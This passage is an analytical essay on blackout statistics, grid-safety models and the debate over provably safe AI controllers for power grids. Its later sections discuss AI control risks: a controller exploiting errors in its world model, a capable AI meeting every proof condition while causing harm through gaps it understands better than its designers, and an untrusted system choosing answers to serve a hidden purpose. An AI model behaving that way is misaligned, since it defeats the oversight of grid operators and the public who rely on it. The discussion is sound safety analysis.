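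After combining duplicate reports and adjusting for growth in demand, Hines and colleagues counted 317 blackouts of at least 300 megawatts over 23 years, or about 14 a year. The median annual number rose from 11 in 1984–1995 to 17 in 1996–2006. With extreme natural events excluded, it rose from 9 to 13, but that increase was not statistically significant. They concluded that large blackouts had not become less frequent, despite two decades of better computing. Since the data end in 2006, they cannot show whether the mandatory standards that began in 2007 helped.

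### Why the average says little about the worst event

Large blackouts are much more common than engineers would expect if sizes followed an exponential distribution. Above some minimum size, their sizes approximately follow a power law:

P(S > s) = (s / s_min)^(−α).

Here S is the size of a blackout, and α controls how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning extreme events remain likely enough to matter.

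Hines and colleagues estimated an α of 1.2 for blackouts above about 1,000 megawatts, which occurred 5.3 times a year. The expected number of blackouts larger than s megawatts each year is therefore 5.3 × (s / 1,000)^(−1.2). For a blackout as large as that of August 2003, listed in their data at 57,669 megawatts, this gives 0.041 a year, or about one in 24 years.

The recorded blackouts above 1,000 megawatts averaged 3,700 megawatts. An exponential distribution with that average gives a completely different answer:

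5.3 × e^(−(57,669 − 1,000) / 2,700) ≈ 4 × 10^(−9) per year,

or about once in 250 million years. Hines and colleagues calculated that the power law, cut off at 700,000 megawatts, has an average of 4,400 megawatts. That is higher than the recorded average but within its margin of error, so the recorded average would not help a planner choose between the two distributions.

They also used the power law to calculate a hundred-year blackout of 186,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of peak demand in the continental United States in 2000. Reducing α from 1.2 to 1.15 raises the figure to 233,000. Both figures extrapolate far beyond any observed event, and the power law must stop holding at some size because a blackout cannot exceed the size of the grid. Neither the eastern nor the western interconnection has ever lost all power, so the data do not show how likely that is.

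Even the average size of a blackout is hard to measure. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied 111 blackouts above 100 megawatts in the western interconnection over 22 years. They estimated an average size of about 1,500 megawatts and a standard deviation of 4,500. With five such blackouts a year, the standard deviation of the annual average is 4,500 / √5, or about 2,000 megawatts. Averaging over 50 years of data would reduce it to about 280. The annual average would be below 1,000 megawatts in roughly two years out of three, so most years would make the grid look safer than it is.

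Carreras and colleagues also estimated risk, defined as probability multiplied by cost, and assumed that cost rises with the 1.5 power of the load lost. Under that assumption, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid to the 22-year record made the estimated risk of large blackouts nearly five times as high. The ratios depend heavily on the assumed costs, but blackouts above 1,000 megawatts still carried more than twice the risk of the smaller group when cost rose only in proportion to the load lost.

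Many reliability statistics leave out the largest events, partly because including them makes annual averages vary widely from year to year. Carreras and colleagues object that this removes the events most relevant to extreme risk. An operator could have excellent official figures and still face a serious chance of a catastrophe.

*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) finds the same problem in local networks. In outage records from five American utilities, α ranged from 0.73 to 1.47. At one utility, the costliest event in 11 years averaged $3,523 per customer, while nine out of ten events cost less than $2.40. If α is 1 or less and costs have no upper limit, the average is infinite. Real costs have a limit, but the average still depends mostly on events too rare to appear in a short record. Ahmad and Dobson therefore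 average the logarithms of the costs, which fluctuate much less. This gives a stable measure of how severe large events tend to be, but it does not estimate their expected cost.

Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tail. In one theory, self-organized criticality, growing demand and limited transmission capacity keep pushing a grid toward the point where small failures can spread widely. In another, highly optimized tolerance, the tail comes from designs that deal efficiently with expected disturbances. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) links the tail to city sizes, which also follow a power law. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) found some support for each of the first two theories in records of component outages, but wrote that nobody had yet fully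 explained the power laws. The cause matters for prevention because, as Carreras and colleagues warn, some measures against small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely, so fewer small failures don't prove that a grid is safer.

A safety specification can allow for heavy tails by setting limits for events of different sizes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which show how often society will accept harm of each magnitude. A regulator could, for example, allow a 1,000-megawatt blackout once a year but a 50,000-megawatt one only once in 1,000 years. Operating records could test the first limit within a decade or two, but the evidence for the second would have to come largely from a model.

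## How much caution each model would have needed, and at what cost

If a few enormous blackouts carry most of the risk, planners may want a model that includes failures beyond those in their records. But the grid has to be prepared for each failure they add, and past some point no plan can cover everything in the model.

### Five reconstructions

The middle column gives the smallest change to the assumptions that would have included what happened, and the last column gives what safe operation would then have required. Both are reconstructions made with hindsight, so they widen only the assumption that failed. An engineer planning ahead would have had to choose among dozens of assumptions or widen them all.

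| Case | Smallest widening | What safe operation would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1989 | A solar storm may trip every compensator whose relay is sensitive to harmonics | Higher relay settings, or much smaller flows from the north during storms |
| Northeast, 2003 | Lines above tall trees may fail at 44 percent of their emergency rating, several within an hour | Trimmed trees, or cutting up to 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron |
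| Arizona–California, 2011 | Losing a neighbor's line may load Imperial's transformers to 130 percent of their rating | 600 MW more generation near the Imperial Valley and 600 less in Arizona |
| Texas, 2021 | Demand may approach 77,000 MW while 34,000 MW of capacity is out of service, for days | Freeze protection for plants and gas wells, or about 20,000 MW from sources that need neither |
| Iberia, 2025 | Plants may disconnect with the transmission voltage at 418 kV, and may control voltage less than the rules require | More plants controlling voltage in the south |

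In most of these cases, making the original assumption true would have cost less than operating safely without it. Hydro-Québec's compensators could already withstand the storm, so the utility only had to change their settings. In Ohio, a utility that relied on only 44 percent of every line's rating would probably have had to cut off customers on any hot day, and trimming trees was much cheaper. Texas could have built more plants, but if half of the new ones had also frozen, it would have needed to build 40,000 megawatts to gain 20,000.

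Spain could have scheduled more gas plants or let solar and wind plants control voltage. In Albustami and Taha's simulation of a grid resembling Spain's, letting solar and wind plants control voltage kept all the large renewable plants connected. The obstacle was partly legal. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy Europe say Spain did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control until it changed the rule in June 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says the technology for the solutions its panel recommended is ready to deploy.

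Even a crude worst-case assumption sometimes predicts only small losses. Kirkham and colleagues found nine lines in the western grid that were over 150 miles long and had no series capacitors to block the current from a solar storm. They simulated losing every transformer next to those lines at once. In the simulation, the grid lost about 3 percent of its generation and less than 0.3 percent of its load, and no cascade followed when they also disconnected everything loaded above 120 percent of its rating. They did not simulate the loss of compensators, which started the Quebec blackout.

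It isn't always clear which assumption is cautious. Hydro-Québec now risks its compensators to protect the grid during storms, while Kirkham and colleagues recommend relays that would disconnect transformers in a severe storm. They accept that this may cause more small outages, because a destroyed transformer can take up to a year to replace.

### Writing caution into a model

In robust optimization, a planner lists the values that uncertain quantities might take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the cheapest plan that works for all of them. If x is the plan, u the uncertain quantities and U the set, the problem is to

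minimize C(x), subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U,

where C is the cost and g ≤ 0 means that the plan meets the specification. The planner needs no probabilities, but the solution gives no assurance about values outside U.

A nondeterministic model applies the same idea to behavior over time. The model can contain a relay that may either trip or stay connected anywhere between 418 and 440 kilovolts, instead of one that trips at exactly 440. The verifier then has to check both possibilities.

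Requiring safety in every case can be too strict when a possibility is real but remote. A planner can use intervals of probability instead. Suppose severe cold comes in 1 to 4 percent of winters and causes a shortage in 20 to 60 percent of those. The chance of a shortage in any winter is then between 0.2 and 2.4 percent, and a guarantee has to use the higher figure. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to handle such imprecise probabilities, as well as Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a related method in which a learning system keeps every world model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it can certify an improvement under all of them.

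A small dispatch problem shows what widening the set costs. Suppose an operator expects demand of 5,000 megawatts tomorrow evening. Each plant can produce between 250 and 500 megawatts while it is running, and none can start or stop during the evening. Ten plants are enough if the forecast is exact. The next three cost an extra $4,000, $10,000 and $30,000 an hour.

| Demand the plan must cover (MW) | Plants running | Lowest possible output (MW) | Extra cost per hour |
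|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 2,500 | $0 |
| 4,500 to 5,500 | 11 | 2,750 | $4,000 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 12 | 3,000 | $14,000 |
| 3,500 to 6,500 | 13 | 3,250 | $44,000 |
| 3,000 to 7,000 | 14 | 3,500 | No feasible plan |

The operator needs 14 plants to reach 7,000 megawatts, but 14 plants cannot produce less than 3,500, which is too much if demand turns out to be 3,000. More plants of the same type would raise that minimum. A 500-megawatt battery would absorb the surplus.

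Albustami and Taha measured a similar trade-off on four simulated grids. With exact voltage readings from each plant, their method certified that 122 of 185 possible disturbances would not trip another plant. A small measurement error reduced the number to 110. With readings only from the transmission network, the method certified none. When they made the relay settings uncertain by 1 percent, only one certificate remained across the three larger grids. No certified plant tripped in their tests, so the caution was justified, but the method gives operators no guidance when it certifies nothing.

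### Checking every combination

The N-1 criterion covers the loss of one element at a time. A cautious planner might want to cover every pair or every group of three. For a grid with 10,000 elements, the numbers of combinations are

C(10,000, 2) = 49,995,000 pairs and C(10,000, 3) = 166,616,670,000 triples.

Albustami and Taha took about 15 seconds on one processor core to simulate one disturbance on a 2,000-bus grid. At that speed, simulating every pair of failures among 10,000 grid elements would take about 24 years, and every triple about 80,000 years. With 10,000 cores, an operator could finish the pairs in a day, but the triples would still take eight years, and the grid would have changed by then. Red Eléctrica counted twelve failures in the Iberian blackout, and there are about 2 × 10^39 ways to choose twelve elements from 10,000.

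A verifier doesn't have to simulate the cases one by one, because a single proof may cover millions of them. But it can't make every combination survivable. Some groups of three will include the only lines into a city, and protecting that city would require building another line or plant. The list also has to include whatever fails, and an ordinary list of grid elements would not have included FirstEnergy's alarm program.

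The most cautious model would allow anything to happen. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at the top of their scale of world models, as a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no world model. Some software may be able to meet such a specification, but a grid cannot, because in some possible worlds every power plant fails at once.

### How small the model error has to be

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most δ a year as long as the model holds, and that the chance of the model failing at some point in the year is at most ε. Any harm must happen either while the model holds or in a year when it fails. Therefore

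total risk ≤ δ + ε.

This is the yearly version of Dalrymple and colleagues' step-by-step bound. Improving the proof reduces only δ. According to AI Frontiers, nuclear standards often require the chance of dangerous failure to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The same guarantee for an AI system that runs a grid requires ε to be below 0.0001, and smaller still if δ is above zero. If the model rests on 100 assumptions, their chances of failure can average no more than one in a million a year.

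In grid models, the assumption that no solar storm will exceed the benchmark contributes about 0.01 to the error rate on its own, or 100 times the allowance. Kirkham and colleagues cite ice-core evidence that storms as large as the one in 1859 occur about once in 500 years. A model that covered every storm up to that size could still leave an error rate of up to 0.002, or 20 times the allowance.

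A long record without model failures could in principle support a small ε. Rearranging the confidence formula applied earlier to Rogers's upgrades gives the number of failure-free years needed for 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than ε:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3 / ε.

For ε = 0.0001, that is about 30,000 system-years without a failure, which would take the four North American interconnections 7,500 years to accumulate. If the proof uses half of the allowance, the requirement doubles to 60,000 system-years. A year without a blackout doesn't necessarily count, because the model may have been wrong without anyone noticing.

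Engineers therefore need other evidence. They can test components far more often than storms or faults occur. If an inverter passes 30,000 laboratory tests without a wrong trip, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 for disturbances like those in the tests. The tests have to be realistic enough to reveal behavior like the dip counting in Virginia's data centers. Planners can also run past events, such as the Texas storm of 1989, through the current model. In some cases, physical limits can replace statistics. For example, a transformer cannot carry more current than the rest of the circuit can supply.

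Less evidence is needed if most model failures are near misses. If only one in 100 leads to harm, the bound becomes δ + 0.01ε, and an ε of 0.01 is low enough when δ is close to zero. Showing that ε is this low takes about 300 system-years of evidence, which a group of similar grids could collect within a few decades. However, someone then has to justify the figure of one in 100, which is hard because one failure can cause the next in a cascade.

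Albustami and Taha compared their method with detailed simulations for 2,782 combinations of a disturbance and a plant, and the method never certified a plant that then tripped in the simulation. Because the method and the simulations used the same grid models, this result supports the method's mathematics but provides almost no information about ε. Albustami and Taha note that the method still needs to be compared with field measurements.

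### What caution costs

Planners compare the cost of caution with the value of lost load, the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of electricity. The 2021 Texas price cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour is a rough proxy for that value. Even if the cuts had stayed at their peak of 20,000 megawatts for three days, customers would have lost 1.44 million megawatt-hours, worth about $13 billion at that price. The Dallas Fed estimated the loss at $80 billion to $130 billion, or at least $55,000 per megawatt-hour. The cold would have caused part of this loss anyway, but the price cap still seems far too low a value for a long winter blackout.

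Protecting a few components from freezing could have kept about 11,000 more megawatts running in Texas, equal to just over half of the peak cuts. This estimate assumes that freezing accounted for 48 percent of the 34,000 megawatts out of service, that protection would have reduced those outages by the 67 percent FERC and NERC estimated, and that the frozen plants were of average size. If protection prevented half of an $80 billion loss once in 50 years, Texas could spend $800 million a year on it and break even, or nearly $5 million a year for a 500-megawatt plant. However, the plant owners would have to pay for it, while most of the benefit would go to customers.

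Load shedding in Ohio would have been even better value. Cutting 1,500 megawatts for five hours costs about $68 million at $9,000 a megawatt-hour, while the blackout cost the United States at least $4 billion. The cut would have been worthwhile if it had a 2 percent chance of preventing the blackout. At the Texas figure of $55,000, which is probably too high for a brief summer outage, it would still have needed only about a 10 percent chance.

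Reserves are more expensive because operators pay for them every day. Britain spends over £3 billion a year on balancing its grid, which covers more than reserves. AI Frontiers reports that the Iberian blackout caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage, which is of the same order as one year of Britain's balancing costs. If balancing only prevented one such blackout every 20 years, it would be a poor investment. Britain has to balance its grid anyway, but the comparison suggests that the cost of extra reserve could quickly exceed its benefit.

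For the Arizona–California case, suppose electricity from plants near the Imperial Valley costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than electricity from Arizona. Shifting 600 megawatts of generation to those plants for six hours on each of 50 hot days would cost $5.4 million a year, roughly a third of the penalty WECC later received.

### Alarms in time, and somewhere safe to go

A runtime monitor and a backup controller can make constant caution unnecessary, if the alarm comes early enough and the backup has a safe state to move to. Switching off a grid causes the harm the specification is meant to prevent, so the safest available state is usually a grid that carries less power or serves fewer customers.

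| Case | Earliest useful warning | Time left | Safest available state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1989 | Unstable voltage the evening before | Hours | Smaller flows, with compensators blocked from tripping |
| Northeast, 2003 | Ten minutes without alarms, by about 14:24 | About 100 minutes | Less demand around Cleveland and Akron |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | Imperial's contingency software | 44 minutes | More local generation |
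| Texas, 2021 | Forecasts of severe cold | About a week | Rotating power cuts |
| Iberia, 2025 | Large voltage swings from about 10:30 | Two hours | More plants controlling voltage |

Béland and Small report that operators in Quebec had to correct voltage instabilities on the evening of March 12. After the first two compensators tripped, a controller would still have had time, though less than half a minute, to prevent the next four from tripping. A machine could act that quickly if its designers knew that the compensators could withstand the distortion.

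The 2003 operators had plenty of time if the monitor itself worked, but they had to act before the Sammis–Star line failed. After that, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the installed protection could have stopped the cascade only with difficulty, if at all. FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) places Imperial's 2011 warning 44 minutes before the Arizona line failed, long enough to start generators that needed 10 or 20 minutes. Once the line failed, the transformers tripped in less than 40 seconds, so a backup that waited for the failure would have had time only to shed load.

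Texas had the longest warning but the worst options, because a week was enough time to schedule plants and buy fuel but not to insulate hundreds of power plants and thousands of wells. A backup controller could have prevented the grid from collapsing, as ERCOT's operators did, but it would still have left millions of people without power.

In Spain, operators who called for another gas plant at 10:30 might have had it running by noon. By the final minute, only automatic equipment could have helped. Albustami and Taha cite the European panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. In one of their test cases, a disturbance tripped four plants. Fast adjustments of 73 megavars prevented all four trips, while 400 megavars of manually switched reactors could not act in time. In another, the voltage passed a relay's limit within 5 milliseconds, and the fastest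 control device needed 20. No backup controller could have helped, so the operator would have had to avoid that state. Hydro-Québec has switched reactors automatically since 1995, based on the voltage and its rate of change.

A monitor also needs the right measurements. One that checked only the transmission voltage near Granada would have found nothing wrong there. Delgrange suggests that a verifier should also mark the parts of a model that rest on too little data. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, though forklifts use it. The verifier should not certify the shortcut until the robot has better data. In Spain, this rule would have marked every plant with unknown relay settings, which might have been most of the plants.

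Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a guarantee expire, so that an AI system would run for a fixed period and then move to a safe mode unless the verifier had approved it again. Under this rule, MISO's bad solution at 12:15 on the day of the 2003 blackout would have ended the guarantee nearly four hours before the cascade. But North American control rooms lost state estimation or contingency analysis ten times in 2024 without any customer losing power, so cutting off customers each time would have done more harm than the failures did.

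If a monitor gives one false alarm a month and a real emergency comes once in ten years, operators face 120 false alarms for every real one. To be worthwhile, the response to each alarm has to cost less than about 1/120 of the disaster it prevents, even if it always works. Hydro-Québec's modest cut in power flows during a storm alert is fairly cheap. Transpower's plan in New Zealand is to remove some vulnerable lines and transformers from service. Béland and Small note that this can change the price of electricity even when the equipment is spare, so the company has a process for calculating the cost each time it uses the plan.

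## Do these failures count against model-based guarantees for AI?

The argument over guaranteed-safe AI began in 2024 and at first was more about DNA synthesizers, drones and chatbots than about power grids. Critics said nobody could model the physical world well enough to prove much about it. Defenders replied that every approach to safety depends on some picture of the world. Blackouts and network outages are a useful test of both positions because operators relied on models every day and investigators recorded in detail what went wrong.

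### Two objections

A proof is a statement about symbols, so applying one to a DNA synthesizer requires accurate rules for how the machine, a virus and the human body behave, and enough measurements to describe their current state. Critics doubt that anyone will have either soon. They note that engineers used formal methods to rule out certain errors in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself.

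Grid failures support this objection more by showing gaps in measurement than gaps in physics. Missing physics contributed to only two of the 13 cases. But MISO's engineers in 2003 lacked the correct status of one line, and Spain's operator could not directly observe rooftop solar panels. Grids are also fairly easy to model, so models of human bodies or societies will presumably miss more.

The critics also ask how anyone can tell whether a proof describes the real machine. The 13 cases strongly support this concern, since each involved a component that behaved differently from its description. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the open problems for ARIA's program. People who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it describes the actual system.

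Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves an AI system safe relative to a world model still has to convince others that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds says of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit," and would rather spend the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

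Texas is the best example. ERCOT's weak point before the 2021 storm was its assumption about how much capacity could fail at once. Nobody disputed its arithmetic, and a proof would not have corrected that assumption. The AWS outage shows another gap that Hatfield-Dodds describes, between a specification and the code meant to implement it, because the later code was incorrect even though the original design was sound.

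Threat modeling would have had some of the same problems, though. People can list only the threats they know about, and a list doesn't show how the threats combine. In 2011 the failure of the Arizona line was a known threat, because the line had failed in July. But people needed a model with the right inputs to see that losing the line would overload Imperial's transformers. Moving the problem into a model can therefore be progress, if people then work on the model.

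### What the defenders answer

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this objection and reply that it applies to every safety method, because each one relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes them explicit. Their main comparison is with testing, where a self-driving car that completes a million test miles has shown a low failure rate only if traffic stays the same. People may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Rogers relied on past success in much the same way before its 2022 outage.

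The reply is correct, but methods differ in how much they assume. During the 2021 winter storm, ERCOT's operators kept the grid from collapsing by relying on little more than a frequency reading and utilities that carried out their orders. A proof that Texas would have enough power all winter would have needed far more assumptions, and several would have been false during that storm.

Defenders also say that a proof can take the model's uncertainty into account. Ammann's thesis mentions a classic tool for proving stability, the Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target. If the function keeps decreasing, the system settles down. Suppose that x is a grid's frequency error in hertz and that

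dx/dt = −0.5x + d,

where d stands for everything the model leaves out. With V = x² as the Lyapunov function,

dV/dt = 2x(−0.5x + d) = −x² + 2xd.

If d always stays between −0.1 and 0.1, V decreases whenever the error is larger than 0.2 hertz, so the error shrinks toward that range. If the modelers trust their model less and allow d to reach 0.3, the range widens to 0.6 hertz and the guarantee is weaker.

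This works well for errors of limited size. But in Spain, plants disconnected at voltages within the model's safe range, and each disconnection made the next more likely. The modelers would have had to know about that process to choose a large enough limit for d.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system could seize control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, the world must be predictable enough to model. I find no support for this in the record of infrastructure failures, and the inference looks weak.

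 A planner can succeed by finding one route that works and correcting course along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route.

A more practical reply is that engineers should design systems that can be verified, instead of trying to verify existing ones. Bridge builders similarly stick to designs whose behavior they can calculate. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by two of their co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, to start with simple sensors and chips that each carry a proof and combine them into larger systems.

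This is a good answer for new software, but grid engineers rarely get to start from scratch. Spain's operator has to run old plants alongside new ones that have different voltage requirements, and such mixtures will last for decades.

### Dalrymple's argument from the Iberian blackout

Dalrymple applied the idea to grids in an article for AI Frontiers on June 5, 2025, less than six weeks after the Iberian blackout. Dalrymple argued that AI could respond to grid trouble within milliseconds, but that operators should not rely on it without a mathematical guarantee. The AI system would have to prove that its actions kept every safety variable within set bounds, and a separate program would check the proof.

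Dalrymple said the guarantee holds only while the system operates in a setting consistent with the mathematical model. Operators would use continuous runtime monitoring to confirm that the setting still matches the model.

While the investigation was still under way, Dalrymple reported that experts at Spain's national grid thought the cause probably involved fluctuations in renewable supply and subsequent problems with synchronization. ENTSO-E (2026) instead describes many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, that led to fast voltage increases and cascading disconnections. The experts were partly right, since rapid cuts in renewable output did contribute. But Spain lost synchronism only after the main disconnections, as a result of the cascade.

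The difference matters because a proof covers only the variables in its specification. Dalrymple suggested that AI could manage batteries better and keep renewable plants from disturbing the grid's frequency. On April 28, a controller built around frequency could have met its specification until the last few seconds. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires that voltage never drop below a certain level, but the danger that day was that it would rise too high.

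That sample was only an illustration, and any grid engineer would add an upper limit. But a limit on the transmission voltage would not have been enough, because the first large group of plants disconnected while that voltage was well within limits. The specification would have had to cover the voltage at the plants' relays.

Dalrymple's criticism of testing has a similar limit. Testers can't try everything, so they might never combine an overheating transformer with a heat wave and a sudden loss of solar power. A verifier could cover that combination if the model contained all three. Dalrymple's other example is a cyberattack that disables several substations at once in a way the testers did not anticipate. If the modelers don't anticipate it either, the proof won't cover it. Proofs protect against unforeseen combinations of events that are in the model, such as the low wind, high demand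 and plant outages that ERCOT never combined before 2021. They don't protect against conditions missing from the model, such as Spain's wrong relay settings.

### Would auditors have caught the bad assumptions?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect explicit assumptions to improve oversight, because regulators and the public could challenge them. ERCOT's experience is discouraging, because its winter forecast stood even though the assessment was published in November 2020 and anyone could have compared its extreme case for outages with the larger losses of 2011.

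NERC's benchmark solar storm is a more hopeful example. The method is public, outsiders have criticized it, and NERC has since extended it. But disclosure helps only if someone has the authority and the motive to act, and in Texas after 2011 few people had both. People also can't disclose what they don't know, such as the default limits on Optus's routers.

A formal proof would have an advantage over these studies because it must include every premise its conclusion needs, so a program can list them all in one place. The assumptions behind a grid are scattered across planning studies, relay settings and operating manuals. But if the model omits relays, no premise about relays will appear on the list. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases.

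### Larger models built by AI

AI systems might build much more complete models than human engineers can. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write a world model as a program that people can read and check. They name accuracy as one of the main challenges and warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

AI would have helped most where the facts existed but collecting them took too much work. AWS has used an AI assistant to find differences between a formal model and its code. Similar tools could read the manuals for thousands of relays and compare them with the settings in grid models. But they could not recover facts that nobody recorded, such as why some Spanish plants disconnected, and companies may refuse to share their data.

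A larger model also has more places for errors. The investigators' model of the eastern grid in 2003 contained 57,600 lines. If an AI system recorded the wrong status for one line in every 10,000, about six statuses would be wrong, and one wrong status was enough to stop MISO's estimator.

Past failures are only a loose comparison, because utilities never had anything like the labor that AI could supply. An AI system could keep checking its model against new measurements and correct many errors before they caused harm. The failures show what information was missing, but not how much of it such a system would have found.

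### Controllers that exploit the model's errors

Suppose a controller compares 100 operating plans, each with a true safety margin of 500 megawatts. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. If the controller picks the plan with the largest estimated margin, that estimate will be about 750 megawatts on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 885, though the true margin is still 500. This happens without any deception, because picking the largest estimate selects the plan whose margin the model overestimates most.

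Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem with specifications, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by scoring higher. This helps, but a controller that minimizes cost will still tend to operate near the limits of its specification, where a small error in the model does the most harm.

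None of the past failures involved an AI controller searching thousands of plans, so they offer only indirect evidence. The most relevant evidence comes from the winter of 2025, when operators kept extra plants running and those plants covered failures that nobody had predicted individually. Dalrymple's article treats much of today's caution as a cost that better information could reduce. But a controller that shut down every plant that was unnecessary according to its model would also remove protection against errors in the model. Operators could prevent this by requiring a fixed reserve, but they would have to pay for plants that are unnecessary according to the proof.

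### Opponents that plan

Unlike storms and trees, attackers look for weak points. Two power lines that fail independently will rarely fail on the same day, but an attacker who can disable both can do so on the same day. A model error rate estimated from accidents is therefore a poor guide to deliberate attacks, and the record of accidental failures probably understates the danger.

The possibility of attack is also a good reason to prefer proofs to tests. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input the model allows. Ammann cites a program run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken into formally verified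 systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

A capable AI controller could be harder to guard against than an outside attacker, because it might understand the model's gaps better than the people who wrote the model. It could satisfy every condition in the proof and still cause harm through something the model omits. No past blackout tests this possibility.

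Another difference favors the defenders: engineers can restrict an AI system's outputs, but not a storm's behavior. Some defenders would accept an answer from an untrusted system only with a proof that it is both correct and the only correct answer. The system could still withhold the answer, but it could not choose among several acceptable answers to serve a hidden purpose. Grid operators usually have many acceptable plans, so to use this method they would need a precise rule that singles out one.

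### How the debate has moved

By early 2025, defenders were describing guaranteed-safe AI as one of several layers of protection. They considered it unsuitable for chatbots but promising for well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains. Critics complained that advocates cited manageable domains to show that guarantees were feasible, but dangerous AI to show that they were important. The blackouts strengthen this complaint because they happened in electricity grids, one of the domains the defenders consider most suitable.

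The two sides are closer on software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified programs, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Faster AI progress has also weakened the old objection that proofs take too much expert labor, though it has done less to answer the objection that somebody must supply an accurate model.

In a newer skeptical argument, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young proposes physically enforced limits that do not depend on software. Protection relays are a rough precedent, and the blackouts in Quebec and Ohio suggest that someone would also need to study how physical limits on AI systems interact.

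None of the reasons given for ARIA's change of focus in November 2025 was that grid models had proved too inaccurate. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and said that its conviction in the program's vision was unchanged. Dalrymple also favored information technology because developers there learn sooner whether something works. In 2026, Ammann added that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient.

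The change does not show that guarantees would work on a grid, either. Ammann acknowledges that it may be intractable to prove explicitly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes that AI can find compact certificates that are easier to check. Those certificates would still depend on the grid model. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed as a first demonstration could protect a grid's communications from intruders, but it would not have prevented the blackouts in Quebec, Ohio, Texas or Spain, because none of them began with an attack.
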